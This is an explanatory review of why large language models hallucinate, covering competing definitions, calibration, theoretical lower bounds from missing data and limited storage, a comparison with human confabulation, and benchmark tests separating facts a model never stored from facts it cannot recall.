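# Hallucination and memory failure in large language models

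## What hallucination and memory mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models sometimes state false things as fact, such as a court case that never took place, a birthday that is five months off, or a remark the user never made earlier in the conversation. Researchers call this hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of them replied "I don't know".

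A language model may hallucinate because of a memory failure, in which it saw the right answer in training but cannot retrieve it. Or it may never have had the answer, and its developers may have built, trained and scored it in a way that leads it to produce an answer whether or not it has one. Better storage and search help with the first problem but do much less for the second.

### Where a fact can sit

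Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the token which really came next gets more probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

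The model answers a question by repeatedly drawing a token from its probability distribution and adding it to the text. It doesn't look up facts at any step. It completes "Einstein was born on" correctly because its weights make the right date probable. When no date is much more probable than the others, the model still produces one, unless training has made "I don't know" a probable continuation.

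A fact in a model's answer can come from three places: the weights (parametric memory), the context window or external memory. The context window is the text the model can read while it answers, including the conversation so far. External memory consists of notes, summaries or documents that the surrounding software keeps outside the model and copies into the context window when needed. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that newer chatbots that remember a user between sessions do so through explicit stored items of this kind, without changing the weights.

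A language model can "forget" a fact in at least three ways. The training data may never have contained the fact. The data may have contained it, but the weights may not have stored it accurately. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) explains this second case by comparison with a compressed database, where a record can be missing or stored so coarsely that the wrong value comes out. For example, if every question has ten equally likely answers, storing one answer exactly takes about 3.3 bits, so 160 bits of memory hold about 48 facts. If 500 facts are forced into the same space, many will come back wrong, even though training covered all of them. Finally, the weights may hold the fact, but the model produces it for one wording of a question and misses it for another. This is a failure of recall, as opposed to a failure of encoding, where the fact never went into the weights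 in usable form.

A model can fail to use a fact that is in its context window. Wang and colleagues filled prompts with paired items and asked about pairs near the middle, using words that did not match the text. Errors rose with the number of pairs, though they offer this only as a qualitative analogue of their theory. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to cut the early part or replace it with a summary, which may leave the fact out. A copy in external memory helps only if a search finds it and puts it back in the window. Here, a fact counts as available when the weights hold it well enough for recall or when the context window contains it.

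### Two definitions that give different answers

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, instead defines them as ungrounded outputs, meaning those supported by neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in its context. It explicitly excludes retrieval errors, such as fetching irrelevant documents in a search, and errors caused by outdated training data or faulty reasoning.

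Suppose a user tells an assistant that her friend Anna's birthday is 9 May, then asks for the date months later. The software searches its notes and retrieves a line about a different Anna, born on 2 June, and the model answers "2 June". This answer is a plausible falsehood, so the model hallucinated under Kalai and colleagues' definition, and a memory failure caused the hallucination. Under Fan and colleagues' definition, the model did not hallucinate, because the text in its context supported the answer and the fault lies with the search. If the search had returned nothing and the model had guessed "9 May", its answer would have been true but unsupported.

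The definition of hallucination therefore partly determines which causes researchers can find. Bad retrieval is among the causes if they count false claims, but it is excluded by definition if they count ungrounded claims. Under the second definition, failure to recall information stored in the weights can still be a cause.

In the philosophy of memory, *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that falsity should not be part of the definition of an invented memory, since the same process can produce a true representation or a false one. This definition, which leaves room for lucky guesses, seems right for a study of causes. It is harder to apply, because nobody can easily check an answer against all of a model's training data. Fan and colleagues instead require citations and check whether the cited source exists and supports the claim, which they use as a proxy for groundedness.

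The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, true or not. In the paper's example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to declare which sources it treats as true and which one takes precedence when they conflict.

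In the broad sense, a hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or has no support in the training data or the supplied text. Fabrication is narrower and means supplying a specific detail, such as a name, date, quotation or citation, without any basis for it. If a note wrongly gives a date as 2 June and the model repeats it, the answer is a hallucination in the broad sense but not a fabrication, because the date came from the note. If the model instead guesses 9 May and happens to be right, the answer is a fabrication even though it is true. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a related class of answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next, with identical instructions. A common misconception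 that a model repeats every time falls outside this class because it is wrong but not arbitrary.

### Two senses of calibration

Calibration also has two meanings, and the arguments about whether models must hallucinate turn on which one is in use.

A pretrained model has distributional calibration when the probabilities it assigns to texts match the frequencies of those texts in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of this property. Among texts to which the model assigns more than a certain probability, the share of all training text that falls in this group should be close to the share of the model's own output that does. A model that had learned nothing about the language could meet this condition by assigning every text the same probability.

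A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct, just as it should rain on about 80% of the days when a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain.

When a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model with good distributional calibration will still tend to complete "X was born on" with a date, because such text usually continues with one. A date picked at random will be wrong 364 times in 365. The same model could still have excellent confidence calibration if, when asked how sure it was, it put its chance of being right at one in 365. This is why Kalai and colleagues can write that aligned models, those which later training has made more helpful and truthful, ought to be poorly calibrated, by which they mean in the distributional sense. Their argument does not imply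 that a model with a sound estimate of its own uncertainty has to invent things.

### Separating memory from answering

A missing fact becomes a fabrication only if the model answers anyway. That gives a simple sum:

fabrications = (fact unavailable, and the model answers anyway) + (fact available, and the model still answers wrongly)

Two hypothetical models each lack the facts to answer 40 of 100 questions and answer the other 60 correctly. The first declines to answer 30 of the 40, and the second declines 5. If all their guesses are wrong, the first invents 10 answers and the second invents 35, even though their memories are equally good and both are 60% accurate.

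On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report slightly higher accuracy for OpenAI's o4-mini than for its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Their similar accuracy does not quite prove that they have similar memory. When the question itself stated how wrong answers and abstentions would be scored, GPT-5-mini came out ahead, so it had probably declined some questions earlier that it could have answered correctly.

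The second term of the sum is not zero either. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question six times. They recorded a fact as missing if the right answer never appeared and as held if it appeared every time. They then asked about the held facts again using altered prompts, some harmless and some containing other wrong answers. The models got between 4% and 24% of the held facts wrong. If each model in the example above got 6 of its 60 available facts wrong, the totals would rise to 16 and 41.

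The two kinds of failure also respond differently to prompting. In this experiment, an added instruction to be entirely factual recovered between 9% and 51% of the held facts, but never much more than 3% of the missing ones. The models were small ones from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the percentages are out of date and the contrast matters more. One weakness is that Simhi and colleagues left out questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. Coarsely stored facts probably fall in this group, where the distinction between "unavailable" and "available" is less clear.

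Most evaluations do not record whether the needed information was available. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) fixes beforehand whether the information is available or accessible, then grades how appropriate the response is under that condition. In one question type, the requested value is missing from the supplied document.

### The same separation in people

Neurologists make a similar distinction in patients with memory disorders. Confabulation is the production of false memories without intent to deceive. Patients typically recount them with conviction, and the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* repeats an old name for the symptom, "honest lying". *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a brain aneurysm burst, who kept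 walking out of therapy sessions because she was convinced that she worked there and had patients to see.

These patients are amnesic, but many amnesic patients never confabulate. The two groups differ in where the brain is damaged. Memory storage depends on the hippocampus and the regions around it. Patients who act on false memories have damage in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, low at the front of the brain, or in areas directly connected to it.

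Schnider uses a picture test to distinguish amnesic patients who confabulate from those who do not. Subjects watch a long series of pictures and say which ones repeat. They then watch the same pictures again, so that every one looks familiar, and say which ones repeat within this second run. Patients who do not confabulate do as well as before. Confabulating patients increasingly claim that pictures have already appeared in the second run when they have not. Those who regain the ability to tell the two runs apart also stop confabulating.

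According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, patients do not confabulate when the normal answer is "I don't know", for instance when someone asks what they did on 13 March 1985. This is evidence against the popular explanation that they fill gaps in memory to avoid embarrassment. De Boer and colleagues nonetheless define confabulation as gap-filling and compare chatbots to patients on that basis, which is perhaps the weakest basis for the comparison.

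Their points about the limits of the comparison are better supported. The behaviour is similar, but the mechanisms differ: a language model has no executive control and no episodic memory, the record of lived events that these patients misplace. Schnider's work suggests a further limit. His patients lack a working check on whether a memory belongs to the present, and most of their false ideas go back to something real, like the psychiatrist's old job, whereas an invented citation need not. The method does carry over to language models. Researchers can compare subjects with equally poor memory and see which of them invent.

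### Four claims and what they predict

People who call hallucination "structural" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One explanation is that the training objective forces models to invent facts. Kalai and colleagues use theorems to argue that a pretrained model with good distributional calibration must produce errors on arbitrary facts, even if its training data contain no mistakes. If so, models should make most of these errors on facts that rarely appear in the data, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary, and few on country capitals, which appear often. The error rate should follow the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. A larger network should not help with a fact that the data never contained. The argument concerns pretrained models, so it does not establish how much later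 training can reduce these errors, and Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is an inherent defect of language models.

Another explanation is that finite storage forces a model to hallucinate. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, imagine a model that has to tell a limited set of true facts from a vast number of plausible non-facts. The data are perfect, and the model may treat everything outside the set as false. They prove that in this idealised setting, under the usual logarithmic loss, the most space-efficient policy is to keep high confidence in all the facts and give some non-facts the same confidence. One might instead expect a model short of space to forget some facts or become vaguely unsure of everything.

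This claim predicts errors even on facts that the training data contained. These errors should become more common as the number of unrelated facts grows and less common as capacity grows, and external memory should help because it lifts the limit. The claim also predicts that, at a fixed capacity, a model that invents fewer answers will refuse more questions to which it has the answer. The careful model in the worked example declined 30 questions that it could not answer and none that it could, which Guo and Li would expect to require a great deal of memory. Wang and colleagues' bound also rests on limited storage, but it shows only that recall must fail. It does not explain why a model answers instead of declining, because the learner in their model has to answer every question.

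The third structural claim is that scoring rewards invention. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If each error also loses a point, the same guess earns −0.8 on average. If developers select and tune models on tests that don't penalize errors, models will learn to guess. If the claim is right, the rate of invention should change when the stated penalty changes, and it can change a great deal while memory stays the same. Scoring doesn't force models to invent, since whoever sets the scoring can change it.

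The claim that hallucination is a retrieval failure conflicts with all three. It holds that the model has the fact in its weights or context window but fails to use it. If so, rewording the question, adding a hint or allowing more intermediate reasoning should bring out the right answer, and the network's internal activity should contain traces of that answer even when the model outputs something else. The claim explains little about questions that have no answer, because there is nothing to retrieve.

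A small experiment by Fan and colleagues shows how hard it can be to choose among these explanations. They used the same question templates to ask models about artworks and research papers that do not exist and about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline questions about the non-existent items and to invent details about the obscure ones. A lack of memory alone cannot explain this, because the models have the least memory of items that do not exist. Fan and colleagues speculate that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, enough to make guessing worthwhile under the usual scoring. A fact with little support, a fact stored too coarsely and a fact that the model holds but cannot recall would all produce much the same results in this test.

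## Mathematical arguments that models must invent

Researchers can rarely tell from an experiment on a working chatbot whether the model never had a fact or stored it badly. They can separate these causes in a mathematical argument because they decide what an imaginary learner sees and how much it can store. Kalai and colleagues study a learner with unlimited storage but incomplete data, while Guo and Li study one with complete data but too little storage. Both learners produce false statements, but under different conditions and with different remedies.

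### Writing a text and judging one

Any language model can classify texts as well as write them, if texts to which it assigns a low probability are counted as wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that classifies texts poorly in this way must also write errors.

The setup is a finite set of plausible texts, such as every sentence that gives some date as a certain person's birthday. Each text is either valid (in the set V) or an error (in the set E), and the sets have sizes |V| and |E|. Training texts come from a distribution p that contains no errors. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and err is the probability that a text drawn from p̂ is an error.

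In the judging task, a coin toss decides whether the model sees a valid text drawn from p or an error picked at random from E. The model calls the text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of cases it gets wrong is err_iiv, where the letters stand for "is it valid". Theorem 1 is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures distributional calibration at a single threshold. It is the gap between the share of training text to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| and the same share for its own output.

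The proof covers the judge's two possible mistakes in turn. If the judge accepts an error as valid, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The judge can also reject valid text. Suppose that 30% of training text lies below the threshold. About 30% of a calibrated model's output must then fall below it too. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| below the threshold.

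The bound can be nearly exact, as in the case of a single birthday. If the training data omit a person's birthday, a model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and err_iiv is one half. No date has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the true rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

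The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always writes "I don't know". If the training text always gives a date, this model's only output is a sentence that never occurs in the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can avoid errors on facts it cannot learn, but only by giving up distributional calibration.

### Birthdays that appear once

Theorem 1 gives a useful bound only when err_iiv is large. Kalai and colleagues define "arbitrary facts" to provide such a case. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list and independently of every other question, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. In the training text, each question is followed by its answer with some fixed probability and otherwise by "I don't know".

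The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364. In the paper's illustration, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

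The "at least" is only approximate, because the correction terms shrink slowly as the number of training examples grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for a hundred million.

The singleton rate matters because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Removing one birthday mention at random from the data has a 20% chance of removing the only mention of that person's birthday. A new mention relates to the full data much as the removed one relates to the rest, so about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the data.

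The model's errors fall on those unseen birthdays, and the singletons only indicate how many there are. In their supplementary proof, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that comes very close to the bound. It memorises every answer it saw, even those it saw once. On an unseen question, it says "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, but when the singleton rate is 20% it still gets almost 20% of questions wrong, without forgetting any answer it saw.

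The same construction explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not prevent hallucination. If people who write about someone's birthday give the date nine times in ten, the calibrated model also gives a date nine times in ten, whether or not it has the right one. It has learned how often the writers didn't know the date, which doesn't indicate whether its own answer is reliable.

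### How far the assumptions hold

There is a fairly strong case that δ is small for pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss when one rescales the probabilities of all texts above the threshold. If the slope were not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and training is designed to find such improvements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add some evidence in their September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Calibration was good after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning. The charts show confidence calibration, which is related to δ but is a different quantity.

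The assumption that facts are arbitrary is less realistic. A surname hints at a nationality and a paper's title hints at its field, so a learner can often do better than chance on a fact it never saw. Real training data also contain mistakes, and users ask questions that differ from the training text. These two departures from the mathematical model raise the error rate.

The paper considers the singleton bound for two examples, country capitals and references to books and articles. The singleton rate for capitals is near zero, so the bound doesn't require models to make errors, and they rarely get capitals wrong. The rate for references should also be low, because authors publicise their work and most references should appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers. Yet invented references are a prominent kind of hallucination, which the bound does not readily explain.

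Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This is a sizeable concession, since it means the argument from missing facts does not cover one of the most familiar kinds of fabrication, which instead looks like a problem of storage or recall.

The theorems also cover only pretrained models. One section of the preprint is headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", where "base" means pretrained. Kalai and colleagues support this with a counterexample, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. It can give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

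The counterexample refutes the claim that every possible model must hallucinate. It is weaker evidence about useful models, because the database avoids errors by answering very few questions. The preprint cites other proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones. Kalai and colleagues make a separate argument, about scoring, to explain why so much hallucination survives later training.

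### A memory too small for its facts

Guo and Li remove the problem of missing data by assuming a learner that has seen every true fact. Its only limitation is how many bits it can store per fact.

The task is then membership testing, which means deciding whether a given claim is on the list of facts. Programmers have long used compact structures called Bloom filters for this. They accept everything on the list, but also some things that aren't on it.

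One way to build a filter with 8 bits per fact is to use a fixed formula that turns the text of any claim into a fingerprint, a number from 0 to 255 that looks random. The filter stores just enough to return the right fingerprint for each fact on the list, and it returns an unrelated number for any other claim. To test a claim, the program computes its fingerprint and checks whether it matches the number the filter returns. A listed fact always passes, and a false claim passes by chance about once in 256 times. If the list holds 1,000 facts and the program also tests a million false claims, it accepts all the facts and about 3,900 of the false claims, or nearly four falsehoods for every fact.

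However it is designed, a filter that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of everything else needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, a classical result that Guo and Li recover as a special case. The filter narrows each fact down from the whole universe of claims to a fraction ε of it, which takes log₂(1/ε) bits of information. Each further bit per fact halves the number of false acceptances.

Their general theorem covers models that give each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. When facts are rare among plausible claims, storing n facts takes about

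n × KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits

where μ_K is the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on non-facts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. The more sharply a model's scores separate facts from non-facts, the more memory it needs.

Under logarithmic loss, the optimal model gives the same confidence, x\*, to every fact and to a fraction q of the non-facts. It gives the remaining non-facts zero. It neither forgets facts nor abstains. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so at 8 bits q is again 1 in 256. A confidence threshold cannot remove the false claims without also rejecting every fact.

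The model's confidence depends on how the training loss weights facts and non-facts. If facts as a group count as much as non-facts as a group, x\* at 8 bits is 256/257, or 99.6%. If every claim counts equally, with 1,000 facts and a million non-facts, x\* is only about 20%, which is the true share of facts among the accepted claims. Such a model would still confuse some falsehoods with facts, but it would not be confident about either. The confident hallucination in the theorem therefore requires a loss that gives the rare facts extra weight. Guo and Li advise developers to emphasise the rejection of non-facts during training.

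The model may also refuse some true facts. A second theorem covers every rule that accepts or rejects claims, and it gives the best possible exchange between the two errors. At 8 bits per fact, the formula gives these values:

| Share of true facts accepted | False claims accepted per million |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 3,900 |
| 90% | about 1,470 |
| 75% | about 290 |
| 50% | about 4 |

Rejecting half of the facts cuts false acceptances by a factor of about a thousand. Most of this reduction comes from storing fewer facts with more bits each. If the model uses 16 bits for each fact in one half of the list, it accepts 15 false claims per million. If it can choose which facts to drop, the figure falls to about 4.

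Guo and Li stress that, in an unlimited universe of claims, a model needs unlimited memory to eliminate hallucination completely unless it rejects everything. That is correct, but the table shows that abstention helps more than the paper's title suggests. A model that may decline to answer can keep its rate of false acceptance low without unlimited memory.

They also tested whether real networks behave this way by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some non-facts received the same high scores as facts, and one model used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 items, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (the identifiers printed on books). These runs used 14% to 22% more information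 than the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not improve the final trade-off.

These are good tests of the theorem but weaker evidence about chatbots, because the networks were trained on labelled non-facts, which ordinary pretraining on text does not provide. The theorem also does not establish how much memory a large model devotes to arbitrary facts. Guo and Li argue that it is far less than one would expect from the number of parameters, since learning grammar and reasoning reduces the training loss more and so takes precedence. Their argument about training is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

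### Where the errors go

Membership testing asks whether a claim is true. A user more often asks an open question and wants an answer, which is the case that Wang and colleagues analyse in their paper of September 2026. Their learner has seen M of N possible questions. Each has K equally likely answers, and the learner has B bits in which to store the ones it saw. It must answer every question. Its overall error rate is at least

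(M/N) × D\*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The first part of the sum covers questions that the learner saw but may have stored too coarsely. D\*(B/M) is the lowest error rate that any method can reach with B/M bits per fact. The second part covers questions that the learner never saw, where it can only guess.

That lowest error rate comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect compression. To keep the error rate at D, a memory needs

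R(D) = log₂K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) bits per fact

where h(D) = −D log₂D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Storing an answer exactly takes log₂K bits. The memory saves h(D) bits by not recording which answers are wrong, and D log₂(K − 1) bits by not recording what the right answers would have been.

Suppose each question has 16 possible answers, so storing an answer exactly takes 4 bits, but the learner has only 2 bits per fact. If it stored half of the answers exactly and guessed the rest, it would get 15/16 of the guesses wrong, or about 47% of all answers. With the best code, it would get only about 29% wrong, since the formula gives 4 − 0.87 − 1.13 = 2 bits when D is 0.29.

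The learner with the best code saves storage by treating the answers as one long sequence and storing the closest match from a limited collection of sequences. The errors can then fall on any fact. Much of the saving, 0.87 bits per fact, comes from not recording which answers are wrong. This learner is right more often, but it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

That makes it a poor basis for saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer now earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses L points. The learner that stored half of the answers exactly can decline the other half and average 0.50 points per question, whatever the value of L. The learner with the best code averages 0.71 − 0.29L if it answers everything.

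| Penalty for an error | Best code, answers everything | Half stored exactly, abstains or guesses on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.53 (guesses) |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 (abstains) |
| 3 | −0.16 | 0.50 (abstains) |

The order changes when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 0.73 points. At a penalty of one point, a mixture of the two does slightly better than either alone. A learner that keeps about 58% of the facts, with 6% of those wrong, and abstains on the rest scores 0.51. Some loss is unavoidable when memory is limited, but whether the learner should take it as false answers or as abstentions depends on how heavily each is penalized.

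The timing of the penalty also matters. If the learner has already stored its facts with the code that minimises errors, every answer has a 71% chance of being correct. If a penalty of 3 points is then introduced, the learner does best to decline every question and score zero. It cannot reach the score of 0.50 because it never stored which answers were safe. If real networks behave at all like this, later training can make a model more cautious but cannot fully replace knowledge that pretraining left out.

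The example also favors the learner that abstains, because it fixes in advance which half to store. Wang and colleagues likewise assume that the learner can consult a list of the questions it saw, and they don't count the memory the list would take. A real network has no such list, and they estimate that storing one would take log₂ of the number of ways to choose M questions from N. For 500 questions out of 5,000, that is about 2,340 bits. The 500 answers take only about 1,660 bits if each has ten possible values, so recording which facts a model holds can take more memory than storing the facts.

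More training data can lower a learner's overall error rate even when it raises the error rate on the facts the learner saw. In one of their calculations, the learner has 160 bits to store answers to 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. When it stores 500 facts instead of 50, its error rate on those facts rises from 1% to 65%, but its error rate over all 5,000 questions falls from 89.1% to 87.5%, because it has some information about more of them.

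### Rules against facts

Most knowledge is less arbitrary than a list of random answers. If Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, a model that has learned how family relations combine can work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother without storing that fact. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) extends the storage argument to a world where some facts follow from others in this way. Guo is also the first author of the membership-testing paper, so the two results are not independent.

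They split the information that a trained model holds about its training data into three parts:

total = rules + arbitrary facts given the rules + which examples happened to be in the training set

The last part does not make a model more truthful. A model needs the other two, which compete for a fixed number of bits. Suppose a model has 8,000 bits and must recognise 1,000 arbitrary facts. If it uses all the bits for facts, it has 8 bits per fact and accepts at least 1 in 256 false claims. If it needs 2,000 bits for rules, it has 6 bits per fact and accepts at least 1 in 64, which is four times as many. A model can therefore reason and generalise well and still invent names and dates.

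Rules can also save memory, because one rule may replace many stored facts. In Wang and colleagues' version, each stored fact answers ten questions, so the learner can answer far more questions with the same memory. The competition that Xu and colleagues describe applies only to facts that no rule can supply.

Their experiments partly support this. They trained transformers of several sizes on an artificial knowledge graph, in which each fact is a sequence of three symbols for an entity, a relation and a second entity. Rules combine the relations much as in the family example, and the number of rules was 16, 256 or 6,400. At a given size, models with more rules to learn accepted more false arbitrary facts, and the effect was smaller in larger models.

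However, the measure makes the result hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at the lowest score that the model gave to any true fact, including derived facts that it had not seen in training. One derived fact that the model inferred badly could lower the threshold for every claim and let in false ones, even if the model's memory for arbitrary facts had not changed. They also say that they did not measure the three parts of the budget directly.

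### Ideal readers and real conversations

Guo and Li, Wang and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all limit what a memory can contain and assume the best possible method of reading it, so their results are lower bounds on the error rate. Poor recall can raise a real model's error rate above these bounds, but none of the theorems here shows by how much.

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on made-up facts, then asked about them both directly and in different words. As the number of facts grew, the model began to fail on reworded questions before direct ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had stored the facts too imprecisely to answer reworded questions. But if the model answers the direct question correctly, its weights must contain the fact, and an ideal reader of those weights would find it under any wording. The extra errors on reworded questions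 are therefore failures of recall, which the theorem does not cover.

The proofs cover even less of what happens in conversation. The storage limits apply to the weights, but a remark the user made ten minutes ago is in the context window. The singleton rate doesn't apply either, because the prompt itself contains the answer. Theorem 1 does have a version with prompts, which Kalai and colleagues use to show what happens when a model cannot use text it has been given.

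One example is the trigram model, a kind of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". In both cases the model is given only "out of", so across the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time. Current models can process the whole sentence and thousands of pages more. The theorem puts a lower bound on their errors only to the extent that they fail to use this text, and only measurement can show how often they fail to use it.

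## Tests of whether a model holds the fact it gets wrong

To test whether a model holds a fact it got wrong, researchers ask again under easier conditions, such as giving a hint, rewording the question or letting the model reason before it answers. If the model then answers correctly, its weights probably held the fact all along. They may not have, because a hint can give the answer away and a model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right.

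### Empty shelves and lost keys

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It distinguishes facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts that it stored but cannot reach (lost keys). In one of the paper's examples, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the famous band that first played there. A benchmark with only the second question would record an error without showing its cause.

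The WikiProfile benchmark has ten questions for each fact. Two test encoding by giving the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would come, usually about 100 words, and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. Four more test recall without the passage. They consist of one question in the direction of the original text (where did Oasis first play?) and one in reverse (who first played at the Boardwalk?), each in two wordings. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

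Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which makes about 4.5 million answers. It passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. Calderon and colleagues then apply two different rules. A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage questions without thinking. It knows the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. The two rules together give five profiles:

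| Profile | Encoded? | Passes all four recall questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking |
| Recall failure | yes | no, even with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking |
| Encoding failure | no | no, even with thinking |

The "inference without encoding" group is small and mixed. The model may have worked the fact out from other facts or guessed it, or the weights may have contained the fact but the passage questions failed to detect it.

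The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11% to 12% even with thinking. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts it had encoded, and this share was larger for stronger models.

Small models store far fewer facts than large ones. In Google's Gemma3 family, encoding failures, where the model hasn't stored the fact, fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Recall failures became more common, peaking at 33% with thinking and 40% without, because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

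### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were more frequent for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. For this model and this material, a lack of storage therefore explains only a small part of the errors on obscure facts, though earlier researchers had mostly explained such errors that way.

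Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when a question starts from B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% when the question followed the direction of the text and 74% when it ran in reverse. But in the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four.

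Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to produce it in one. The multiple-choice result does not quite show this. When Oasis is among the options, a model can use the forward association alone to check whether the Boardwalk fits each band. Similarly, a phone book sorted by name makes it easy to check a suspected owner of a number but hard to find an unknown one. On either reading, the weights hold the fact, so the error is a failure of recall.

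### What widens the gap

Part of the gap between 95% encoded and about 70% directly recalled comes from the different scoring rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two encoding questions, but as directly recalled only if it passes all four recall questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and the questions are independent. It would be scored as encoding 99% of the facts and directly recalling only 66%, a gap of 33 points even though the passage made no difference.

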